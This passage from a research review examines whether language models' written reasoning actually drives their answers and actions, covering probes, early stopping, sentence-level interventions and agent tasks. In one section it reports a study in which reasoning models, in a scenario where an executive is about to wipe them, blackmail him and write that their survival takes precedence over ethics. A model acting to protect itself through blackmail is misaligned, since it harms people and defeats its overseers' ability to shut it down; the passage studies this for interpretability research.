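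These models often have information they could use to decide when to stop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and above 0.9 for the best model on AIME problems. They could often make this prediction before the model had finished writing the answer. The models kept reasoning anyway, so much of their checking seems to be habitual rather than a response to doubt.

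But a check can matter even when it finds nothing. If the disk assistant looks inside the backups folder, finds nothing important and deletes it, a truncation test would count the check as unnecessary. Yet the assistant might have asked first if it had found something important, as the technicians did when they found wedding photos.

We should judge a safeguard by the share of mistakes it catches. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 80 of 100 cases, and checking corrects 3 of the 20 mistakes without changing any right answers. The checks then confirm 97 first answers, including 17 that are wrong. We can't tell from the 97% confirmation rate alone how many mistakes the checks missed.

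To measure it, researchers can put a mistake into the reasoning themselves. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a correct solution, or the same beginning with one arithmetic error, and looked for "wait" in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word followed 47.1 percent of the texts with an error and 19.9 percent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. A standard measure from signal detection combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

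$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, and $d'$ is zero if the word is equally likely with or without an error. Training raised $d'$ from 0.77 to 1.29. So in this model the use of "wait" does depend on what the text contains, and training made it a better signal of errors, although it still appears after a quarter of the correct texts.

Flagging a mistake helps only if the model then fixes it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes three things that can happen when a model continues from reasoning with an inserted error. It may correct the error in its text, reach the right answer without mentioning the error, or carry the error through to a wrong answer. So when the answer is right, researchers still have to read the continuation to find out whether the model got there by correcting the error in its text. Lanham and colleagues also inserted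 mistakes and let the model continue. The answers changed often on AQuA and rarely on ARC Easy, but their score counts only whether the answer changed, so it can't distinguish a mistake the model caught from one it ignored.

### The cost of stopping early

If the text a model writes after its answer settles did nothing, a developer could save money by cutting it off. Several groups have tried this, and the loss of accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much the missing text contributed.

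Zhang and colleagues stopped models once their probe showed high confidence that an answer was correct, which saved up to 24 percent of tokens without lowering accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped models after an answer had appeared, which saved 24.5 percent of tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percent. With Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe reached 95 percent confidence, which cut its reasoning by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. A similar rule with a 90 percent threshold could have returned the wrong answer to the Python question.

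Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 to recognise when gpt-oss-20b had settled on its final answer. Stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39 percent of the tokens but kept only 89 percent of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent while only 6 percent of the tokens were saved, so the probe must sometimes have signalled too soon. In any such test, part of the accuracy loss comes from stopping before the answer has settled, and only the rest reflects what the later text would have contributed.

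On a benchmark, stopping early is worth losing two points if it greatly shortens the reasoning. It is riskier when actions can't be undone, because the loss is concentrated in the few cases where more reasoning would have changed the outcome. If the fact that deletion is permanent appears late in the disk assistant's reasoning in one run out of fifty, and leads it to check with the user first, then stopping early would leave 98 percent of its actions unchanged but delete one user's backups in every fifty runs.

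## Which steps carry the result

Stopping the reasoning early removes everything after one point, but a text can have one important sentence in the middle of many that have no effect. Researchers therefore test sentences one at a time by deleting a sentence, changing it, stopping the network from attending to it, letting the model write something else in its place, or training its content out of the network. These tests often give different results for the same sentence, partly because each one also changes something else.

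### Three sentences and five tests

Suppose the disk assistant has 500 gigabytes of files and must work out how much will remain if it deletes a backups folder of 180 gigabytes and a video folder of 65. It writes:

1. "180 + 65 = 245."
2. "So the two folders hold 245 gigabytes."
3. "That is a lot of old files."

The model then answers 255. The answer depends on the first sentence, which works out the total. The second sentence repeats the first, and the third is a remark that the answer doesn't need.

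We can score these sentences by hand if we assume the model follows three simple rules. If the text gives one total, the model subtracts it from 500, even if it is wrong. If the text gives two different totals and one is right, the model uses the right one. If the text gives no total, the model does the whole calculation at once and gets 255 only 40 percent of the time.

Deleting either the first sentence or the copy alone leaves the chance of 255 at 100 percent, because the other still gives the total. Deleting both lowers it to 40 percent. Deletion also shortens the text and can leave later sentences referring to something no longer there.

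If researchers change 245 to 247 in only one of the two sentences that give the total, the model uses the correct total and its answer doesn't change. If they change both, the model answers 253. Corrupting a step keeps the reasoning about the same length, but it adds a contradiction that the model may detect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, proposes a version of this test that corrupts individual steps and standardises the drop in the model's confidence.

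Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and stop later positions from attending to a sentence. Blocking the first sentence doesn't change the answer here, because the model can still read the copy, but it makes the "245" in the copy harder to predict, since the network has to add the numbers again. Blocking can show which sentences depend on which, but it makes the network process text in a way it never did in training.

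Resampling lets the model write a different first sentence and carry on from there. Suppose that in 80 percent of these runs it writes "500 − 180 = 320" and then subtracts 65, which also gives 255. In the rest it writes no calculation and is right 40 percent of the time. Its accuracy is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.88$, so the first sentence scores 12 points. Everything after the sentence changes too, so this score measures the total effect of writing it.

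The table gives the fall in the chance of answering 255, in percentage points.

| Test | Load-bearing step | Redundant copy | Decorative remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing its number | 0 | 0 | No number to change |
| Blocking attention to it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling from it | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the last method, unlearning, researchers train the network until it is less likely to produce the sentence, then prompt it for an answer without any reasoning text. The step and its copy contain the same sum, so erasing either should have about the same effect, and erasing the remark should have none. But changing the network's weights can also damage other information stored in them.

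### Plans and second thoughts

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each sentence, they compared 100 runs that kept it with 100 runs that restarted just before it. The average attempt had 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one attempt would take over 14,000 runs.

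In many of the new runs the model simply wrote the same thing again in other words. The researchers therefore kept only runs in which the replacement differed in meaning, which they judged by turning sentences into vectors and comparing them. They then compared the answers $a$ with and without the original sentence:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

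This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. If the disk assistant deletes the folder in 90 percent of runs with "nobody has touched it in two years" and in 50 percent of runs with a different sentence, the importance is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence on average than recalled facts or calculations, although calculations were the most common kind. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors. They found a similar pattern in a smaller Llama model. When they instead forced an answer right after each sentence, calculations had the most influence. A plan has little effect on an answer the model must give immediately, because the model hasn't carried out the plan yet.

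In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. The share of runs that ended correctly fell from the sixth sentence of the reasoning to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have shown the rise, because it had not yet done the conversion.

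A calculation can score low in this test even though the answer depends on it. Once the plan is to convert the number, the model will usually do the conversion whichever sentence comes next, just as the disk assistant usually reaches 255 by another sum. The model also rarely writes something different at such a point, so these scores rest on few runs and are noisy. The researchers chose problems on which the model was unsure. On an easy problem, probably no single sentence could change the answer much.

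They also blocked attention to each sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the difference is expected, because blocking measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects.

Attention heads are the units that each compute their own attention weights. Some of them concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling 512 such heads, out of 1,920 in total, lowered accuracy from 64 to 28 percent. Disabling 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37 percent, so accuracy depends somewhat more on the heads that concentrate on a few sentences.

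### Sentences the model would not have written

Several of the same researchers tested how much the source of a replacement sentence matters (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Branches*). They gave four reasoning-trained models a scenario in which an AI assistant reading a company's emails learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as doubts or ethical concerns.

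The rate of blackmail changed little when the researchers added sentences to the model's reasoning that they had written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. The effects were much larger when they resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, and some kinds of sentence reduced blackmail by as much as 100 percent. Handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is.

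Resampling is a fairer comparison because only the random draw decides which sentence the model writes. But the sentences can still differ in content. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", was an objection to a particular plan, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything. Some of the resampled sentences' advantage may therefore come from being more relevant.

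The advantage is also less clear in maths, where 32 percent of resampled sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 9 percent of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context.

Removing a sentence does not test the effect of its idea if the model expresses the same idea two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them completely hardly changed what the models did, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing plans had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes.

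Keeping only runs in which an idea never returns is a problem because it selects runs by what happens later. A run that never mentions a plan to threaten someone will rarely end in a threat, whatever the removed sentence did, so the importance of plans is probably exaggerated. The same selection would more likely exaggerate the effect of the survival statements than hide it, which makes their near-zero score more convincing. But that score covers only the written statements. The models could have had a tendency to protect themselves that worked through their activations, and Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out.

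Influence can also be spread over many sentences. The researchers took 40 texts that never mentioned a hint, even though the hint had led the model to a wrong answer. They removed the hint from the question and added longer and longer beginnings of each text after it. The share of runs ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model write "wait" 30 percent less often. Deleting any one sentence from such a text would probably change the results little, even though the text as a whole led the model toward the hinted answer.

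A sentence can also predict the outcome with almost no effect on it. When Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants, "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99 percent of the time, but writing it had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. For one applicant, a remark about being bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points.

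### Scoring every step in a calculation

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to solve the problem of redundant copies by testing each step twice. They changed the numbers in the step by one, two or three, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well. After each change they made the model answer at once. Let $P(c,x)$ be the probability of the model's original answer, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are not, and $x$ does the same for the step itself. The True-Thinking Score is:

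$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(1,1) - P(1,0)\big| + \big|P(0,1) - P(0,0)\big|\Big)$$

The first difference measures whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is sound, and the second measures whether the step can produce the answer when what comes before it is unsound.

In the disk example, nothing comes before "180 + 65 = 245", so both differences are 1 and the score is 1. Changing the copy has no effect while the first sentence is intact, so the copy's first difference is 0. Its second difference is 1, because the copy holds the only correct total once the first sentence is changed, and its score is therefore 0.5. The remark scores 0. This method distinguishes all three sentences, which none of the tests in the table did.

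Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the changes moved the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model on AIME problems, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent above 0.7. These thresholds are much higher than 0.005, so the AIME figures don't show how many of that model's steps were decorative.

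Written checks could also have almost no effect on the answer. In one case, a model simplified an expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. Changing the numbers in the verification altered the probability of the answer by less than a hundred-billionth.

The score is less suited to steps that state a plan. In the maths tests, the researchers changed the numbers in a step, or dropped the step if it had none. They always forced an answer right after the step, before the model could carry out a plan. "Let me convert this to decimal" would therefore score close to zero, even if it turned a failing attempt into a successful one, as the thirteenth sentence did in the binary problem. Some steps that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative could be thought anchors by Bogdan and colleagues' measure.

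Many low-scoring steps seem dispensable once the text is complete. Removing the lowest-scoring half from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning kept most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The researchers also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened texts. On MATH, its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The researchers call this a 66 percent reduction, but it is about a third, since 488 is two thirds of 732.

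Finally, they looked for a direction in the activations that distinguishes steps the model uses from steps it doesn't. They derived it from steps with a score of zero and steps scoring at least 0.9, and steered with it. In one test, the model had ignored an error in a step and answered correctly, and the researchers steered it towards using the step. In another, the error had misled the model, and they steered it away. These are the percentages of answers that changed at the most effective layer, for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

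| Model and problems | Towards the step | Random vector | Away from the step | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, AMC | 55.0 | 4.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1, AMC | 17.6 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, MATH | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |

Steering made the Qwen model follow errors it would otherwise have ignored, and a random vector almost never did. The steering direction came from AMC competition problems but also worked on other problem sets. The evidence that steering can make a model disregard a step is weaker, particularly for Llama on MATH, where a random vector did nearly as well. Steering towards a step also raised the model's attention to it by 193 percent on average. Whether a model uses a sentence seems to depend on the sentence and also on something inside the network that researchers can adjust.

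### Erasing a step from the weights

If researchers delete a sentence such as "magazines are printed on paper" from a model's written reasoning, the model may still have that fact stored in its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model to unlearn each step separately, then asked it to answer without any reasoning text. They tested four small models on multiple-choice questions.

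Unlearning at least one reasoning step changed the answer to between 22 and 71 percent of questions, depending on the model and the question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than putting a mistake into a written step. After unlearning, the models usually also wrote reasoning that supported a different answer. Their general knowledge scores hardly changed.

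But answers to unrelated questions from the same set changed about 1 to 5 percent of the time after each round of unlearning. This test counts a text as faithful if erasing at least one of its steps changes the answer, so a text with more steps is more likely to pass by chance. With five steps and a 4 percent chance of an accidental change at each, about 18 percent of texts would count as faithful by chance. That is well below most of the observed rates, but not negligible compared with the lowest.

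Tutek and colleagues also regard their figures as a lower bound, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer, or the training may fail to erase the step. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes cases where the writing changed the answer. A successful test therefore shows that a sentence states something the network uses, which is relevant to explanatory faithfulness, but not that writing the sentence affected the answer.

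People were poor judges of which steps the model relied on. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing that step.

### Editing a rubric, a checklist or a trace

When researchers edit reasoning written in ordinary prose, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using intermediate steps that determine the answer by a rule. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and adding up their weights. If the researchers flipped an item, only one new grade was correct. The other tasks used a checklist for fact-checking, a query on a table, and a step-by-step trace of a computer program.

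Twelve models were tested with built-in reasoning switched off. In fact-checking, the verdict matched the model's own checklist 72 percent of the time on average, but it matched both before and after an edit only 49 percent of the time. On program traces, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74 to 16 percent, probably because it could work out the result from the program without the trace. Since ignoring a wrong value can be sensible, the low score is a problem mainly for a user who expects edits to take effect.

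Models followed edits that introduced errors into a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. But the corrections were tested only on questions where the model had made a mistake, so those questions may have been harder.

When Somov and colleagues gave models a tool to apply the rule, so that the model only had to copy the edited structure into a tool call, the difference between the two rates fell below 3 points in most cases. This suggests that some failures happened because models had difficulty applying the rule, as when a small model adds up a rubric incorrectly. It also shows that having a program compute the result from an intermediate step is a practical way to make the result depend on that step. Telling the model to trust the edited structure helped much less reliably.

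### When the test changes what it measures

An edit may also make a model stop using a sentence it would normally use. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B and 256 additions of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next.

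The model followed an altered step 39.3 percent of the time on average across five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When the researchers let it continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73 percent of the 60 texts they read. In others, it reached the right answer by ignoring the error or by adding a strange extra step, such as "252 + 500 - 325".

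The usual explanation would be that the model often didn't need the written number, but it may instead have detected the error and turned its attention elsewhere. Kang and colleagues tested the second explanation by recording attention patterns from unedited additions and forcing the model to use them while it read an edited one. For the second of the three additions, the model then followed the altered number 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when it could adjust its attention. Forcing patterns from other edited texts gave 14.7 percent, so forcing alone did not produce the effect.

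The simple edit therefore probably underestimated how much the model normally relied on that number. A single wrong digit was enough to change the route, which goes further than a backup taking over when the main route fails. However, forcing attention is an unusual intervention, and most other steps showed the effect less clearly.

Resampling is less likely to cause this problem because the model writes the replacement itself. But resampling can test only sentences that the model might plausibly write. A model that adds correctly will almost never write 611 in place of 511, so researchers who want to know how it uses the 511 have to change the number themselves.

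## Whether actions follow the written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a right answer, so when researchers damage a model's reasoning, the model can recover by working the answer out again. An assistant choosing what to do often has no single right answer to work out. If researchers replace the disk assistant's reasons for deleting the folder with reasons for asking first, neither action is wrong in the way that a sum can be wrong.

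Actions also change the situation. Once the assistant has moved a folder, the listing it read earlier is out of date, and so is any reasoning based on that listing. The assistant can also delay a choice, for instance by looking inside the folder first. Several research groups have therefore studied models that move files, step through a grid, bet at poker, cooperate or defect, refuse requests and navigate for a car.

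### A file that may be locked

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a task close to the disk example. The models had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching any locked ones. They started with a list of the locked files. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job locked an unlocked file or unlocked a locked one. The job's message named the file but not its new state, so the model had to work that out from the history.

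When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file, compared with about 2 percent when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the share from 15.2 percent to less than 5 percent.

To test whether the models acted on their written reasoning, the researchers made pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one file started out locked, which never came up again. When Qwen3-8B used the reasoning it had written for each history, it moved this file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked, and never when it was locked. (In the other pairs it did something else, such as checking a file.) The researchers then combined the locked history with the reasoning the model had written for the unlocked one, and the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the prompt still listed the file as locked.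 When only the history changed and the reasoning stayed the same, the model treated the file differently in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap.

### Facts in the text and plans in the text

Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a much smaller change. They swapped "locked" and "unlocked" wherever the model's own reasoning described the file's state, and left everything else alone. In all but one pair, this did not change whether Qwen3-8B moved the file.

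The edit did affect the model in other ways. When the researchers asked whether the file was locked, Qwen3-8B was much less confident in the original value. In the locked histories, the edit also raised the log-probability of moving the file, with an increase 28 percent as large as the full swap's. But the edit left the plan in place. After one edit, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included an instruction not to touch it and described report.txt as the only unlocked file. The model then locked report.txt, as the unedited plan implied.

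The contrast suggests that the command depends mainly on the part of the text that states the next action. Suppose the disk assistant writes, "There is another copy of these backups, so I'll delete the folder." If researchers change only the first half to "There is no other copy", the assistant may still delete the folder, because the stated action is unchanged.

The lock statements could still have shaped the plan while the model was writing it, since the edit came after the plan was finished. To test this, researchers would have to change a statement and let the model write the rest again, as in resampling. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that used a pronoun, so some of the original facts remained. In terms of the four conditions for guidance, the swap is good evidence that the written plan determines the action, but weaker evidence that the meaning of the facts led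 to the plan.

Another test shows that accurate facts alone can't replace the model's reasoning. On 400 saved histories, the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The table lowered the share of attempts aimed at locked files from 49 to 32 percent, compared with 6 percent when the model used its own reasoning. Even with the table, the model often moved a file listed as locked. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 43 to 101 attempts, but the gap is large. The reasoning seems to help partly by connecting the facts with what the task allows.

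### When the situation has changed

In a harder set of 122 pairs, the file's lock flipped once before the decision, so the opening list was out of date. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the old value. It moved the file in 17 pairs when it was now locked and in 4 when it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file in 39.

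Reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, but it didn't make the model move the unlocked file more often (13 times without reasoning and 12 with it). Swapping the reasoning changed little, because the model's own reasoning nearly always led it to leave the file alone, locked or not. A swap can reveal an influence only when the two texts lead to different actions, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored what it had written.

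Old reasoning can also mislead a model. The researchers took histories in which the model's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that its lock had flipped. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. When the model had the notes and also reasoned again, it still moved the file in 21. A model should keep to its plan until something relevant changes, as the lock did here, but this model needed new reasoning to adjust and even then didn't always do so. Numbering the announcements in the prompt halved these mistakes when the model reasoned, so it had probably been confusing one flip with another.

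### Steps through a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote its reasoning, typically about 1,500 tokens, and moved left, right, up or down.

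The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose a move. The probability of its final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average, then settled at a median of 49 percent of the way through. In 753 decisions the text contained a clear conclusion, and the preferred move had nearly always settled before that, by a median of 523 tokens.

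This lead is weaker evidence of a hidden decision than it may seem, because the text before a conclusion can already contain everything needed to reach it. For example, someone who has read the route to the key knows the next step before reading "so I should go up".

To test whether the written reasoning affected the move, Okcu and colleagues paired the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made 0.13 to 0.17. The borrowed reasoning had this effect even when they used only its first tenth. About two thirds of the sentences written before a preference settles describe the grid, so the early text may have changed the model's move by misstating its position in the grid.

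Adding a single sentence could also change the model's move. The researchers inserted a claim that, on a second look, the model's second-choice move was the correct one. The model switched to that move every time if it had been giving the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases. But the model had to move straight after reading the claim and couldn't check it against the grid. When Kang and colleagues at Brown University altered a sum and let the same model keep writing, it often corrected the error.

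Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers did this at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate how settled the model's decision was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than adding a random vector did. Replacing all of a layer's activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8 percent of the time at the best layer they tried.

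This comparison between text and activations is uneven, because the edits covered 12 tokens at one layer, while borrowed reasoning could run to hundreds of tokens and affected every layer. Gong and colleagues could switch tool calls on and off by changing one token's activations, so the weak result here may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong place or vector. The researchers conclude only that these particular edits don't reliably control the move.

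In the grid experiments, the model also walked into a wall in three cases even though, when asked separately, it correctly said that the way was blocked. In one set of decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. So the reasoning rarely changed the move by correcting a simple mistake about the grid. It may have changed the planned route, which the questions didn't cover.

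### From reasoning to conclusion to bet

A model can reason well but then draw the wrong conclusion and act on it, or draw the right conclusion and do something else. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing-doing inconsistency" for cases where a model's reasoning points to one action and the model takes another. The term covers both failures.

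For *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play Texas Hold'em in a simulator. In one version, the models had to end their reasoning with a line stating their decision, then give the action in a fixed format. The action contradicted the stated decision 0.7 percent of the time for Haiku, 1.8 percent for Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

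Wang also tried to find the conclusion by searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise". This gave mismatch rates of 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Flash-Lite. Most of the difference came from the search, because a player thinking through a hand mentions several actions and the search often picked the wrong one. A study that infers conclusions this way could report a large gap between words and actions when there is hardly any.

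For the step from reasoning to conclusion, the models had to write down two numbers and a rule before their decision. One number was equity, the chance of winning the hand. The other was the pot odds:

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are $10/60 \approx 0.167$. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule, which together imply a raise. But it decided to call, and explained that the hand had only "marginal strength".

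Haiku departed from its own rule like this in 11.3 percent of its decisions, and 217 of the 218 departures were towards caution. If it had been bad at comparing numbers, the mistakes should have gone both ways. In a separate test, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. DeepSeek-Reasoner departed from the rule in only 3.1 percent of decisions. Its errors came mostly from poor estimates of equity and from close calls.

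The models nearly always did what they said they would, but Haiku's decisions didn't always follow from the reasons it gave. The rule is a crude guide to poker, and Haiku may have been right to be wary of weak hands. That would justify the bet, but a reader who saw only the numbers and the rule would still expect a raise.

Wang compared texts with actions but didn't change the texts. We would expect the stated decision and the bet to match closely if the statement guides the bet, but also if the model's choice to call was already fixed before it wrote either. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning, which helps to rule out the second explanation for the file task, because the action followed a plan that the model would not have written for that history.

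### Working out whom to trust

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. In a single round, defecting always scores more. Over many rounds, the best choice depends on the opponent.

For example, an opponent playing "tit for tat" starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If there is always a 70 percent chance of another round, always cooperating earns $3/(1-0.7) = 10$ points on average, while always defecting earns $5 + 0.7/(1-0.7) \approx 7.3$.

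In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning play 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of opponent. The model saw only the last ten rounds and wasn't told which kind it was playing. One kind, "grim", cooperates until the model defects and then defects forever. After each sentence of the reasoning, they asked the model which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The table compares its answers before and after the reasoning.

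| Opponent | Right opponent, before | Right opponent, after | Chance of best action, before | Chance of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning greatly improved the model's choice of move against four opponents. Against two of these, the model still usually failed to identify the opponent, but it tended to defect when unsure, and defecting was usually the best move. Against an opponent playing tit for tat, the same habit made it do worse. When the model defected, the opponent defected back, and the resulting record of mutual defection misled the model because it looked just like a game against someone who always defects. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model finally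 named the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier in its reasoning and then argued itself out of it.

The model's view of the opponent usually settled before its action did. Its view settled at a median of 29 percent of the way through the text when the opponent always defected and 88 percent when the opponent played tit for tat, while the action settled at 98 percent. Changes in the model's view of the opponent also predicted later changes in its action better than the reverse. This fits the model first identifying its opponent's strategy and then choosing an action. But the evidence is mostly about timing. The researchers removed sentences one at a time, but they measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences, not its move.

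Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the text left out, using a method that translates activations into the words they tend to make likely. In one game, "exploit" appeared in the activations 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In 73.9 percent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the activations but never in the text. The method counts a word if it is among the top 20 candidates at any token, so a word can easily qualify in a long text. Nobody removed these ideas to see whether the move changed, so it is unclear whether the ideas missing from the reasoning affected the move.

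### Refusing and complying

Reasoning seems likely to help a model refuse dangerous requests, because the model can first consider what the user might do with an answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which looked suspicious.

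One study compared each model's usual response to a request with reasoning switched on and off, using 32 replies per request in each condition. For between 70 and 97 percent of requests, the usual response, whether refusal or compliance, was the same either way. Where reasoning changed the response, it didn't make any model better overall at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models became more likely to comply with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

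A probe could also predict the result before the model wrote any visible reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers checked that the first word of the reasoning didn't reveal the result. They didn't compare the probe with a classifier given the request itself, so the probe may have partly detected how dangerous the request sounded.

Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning at several points and sampled eight replies from each to see when the result became fixed. They measured disagreement among the replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the replies agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

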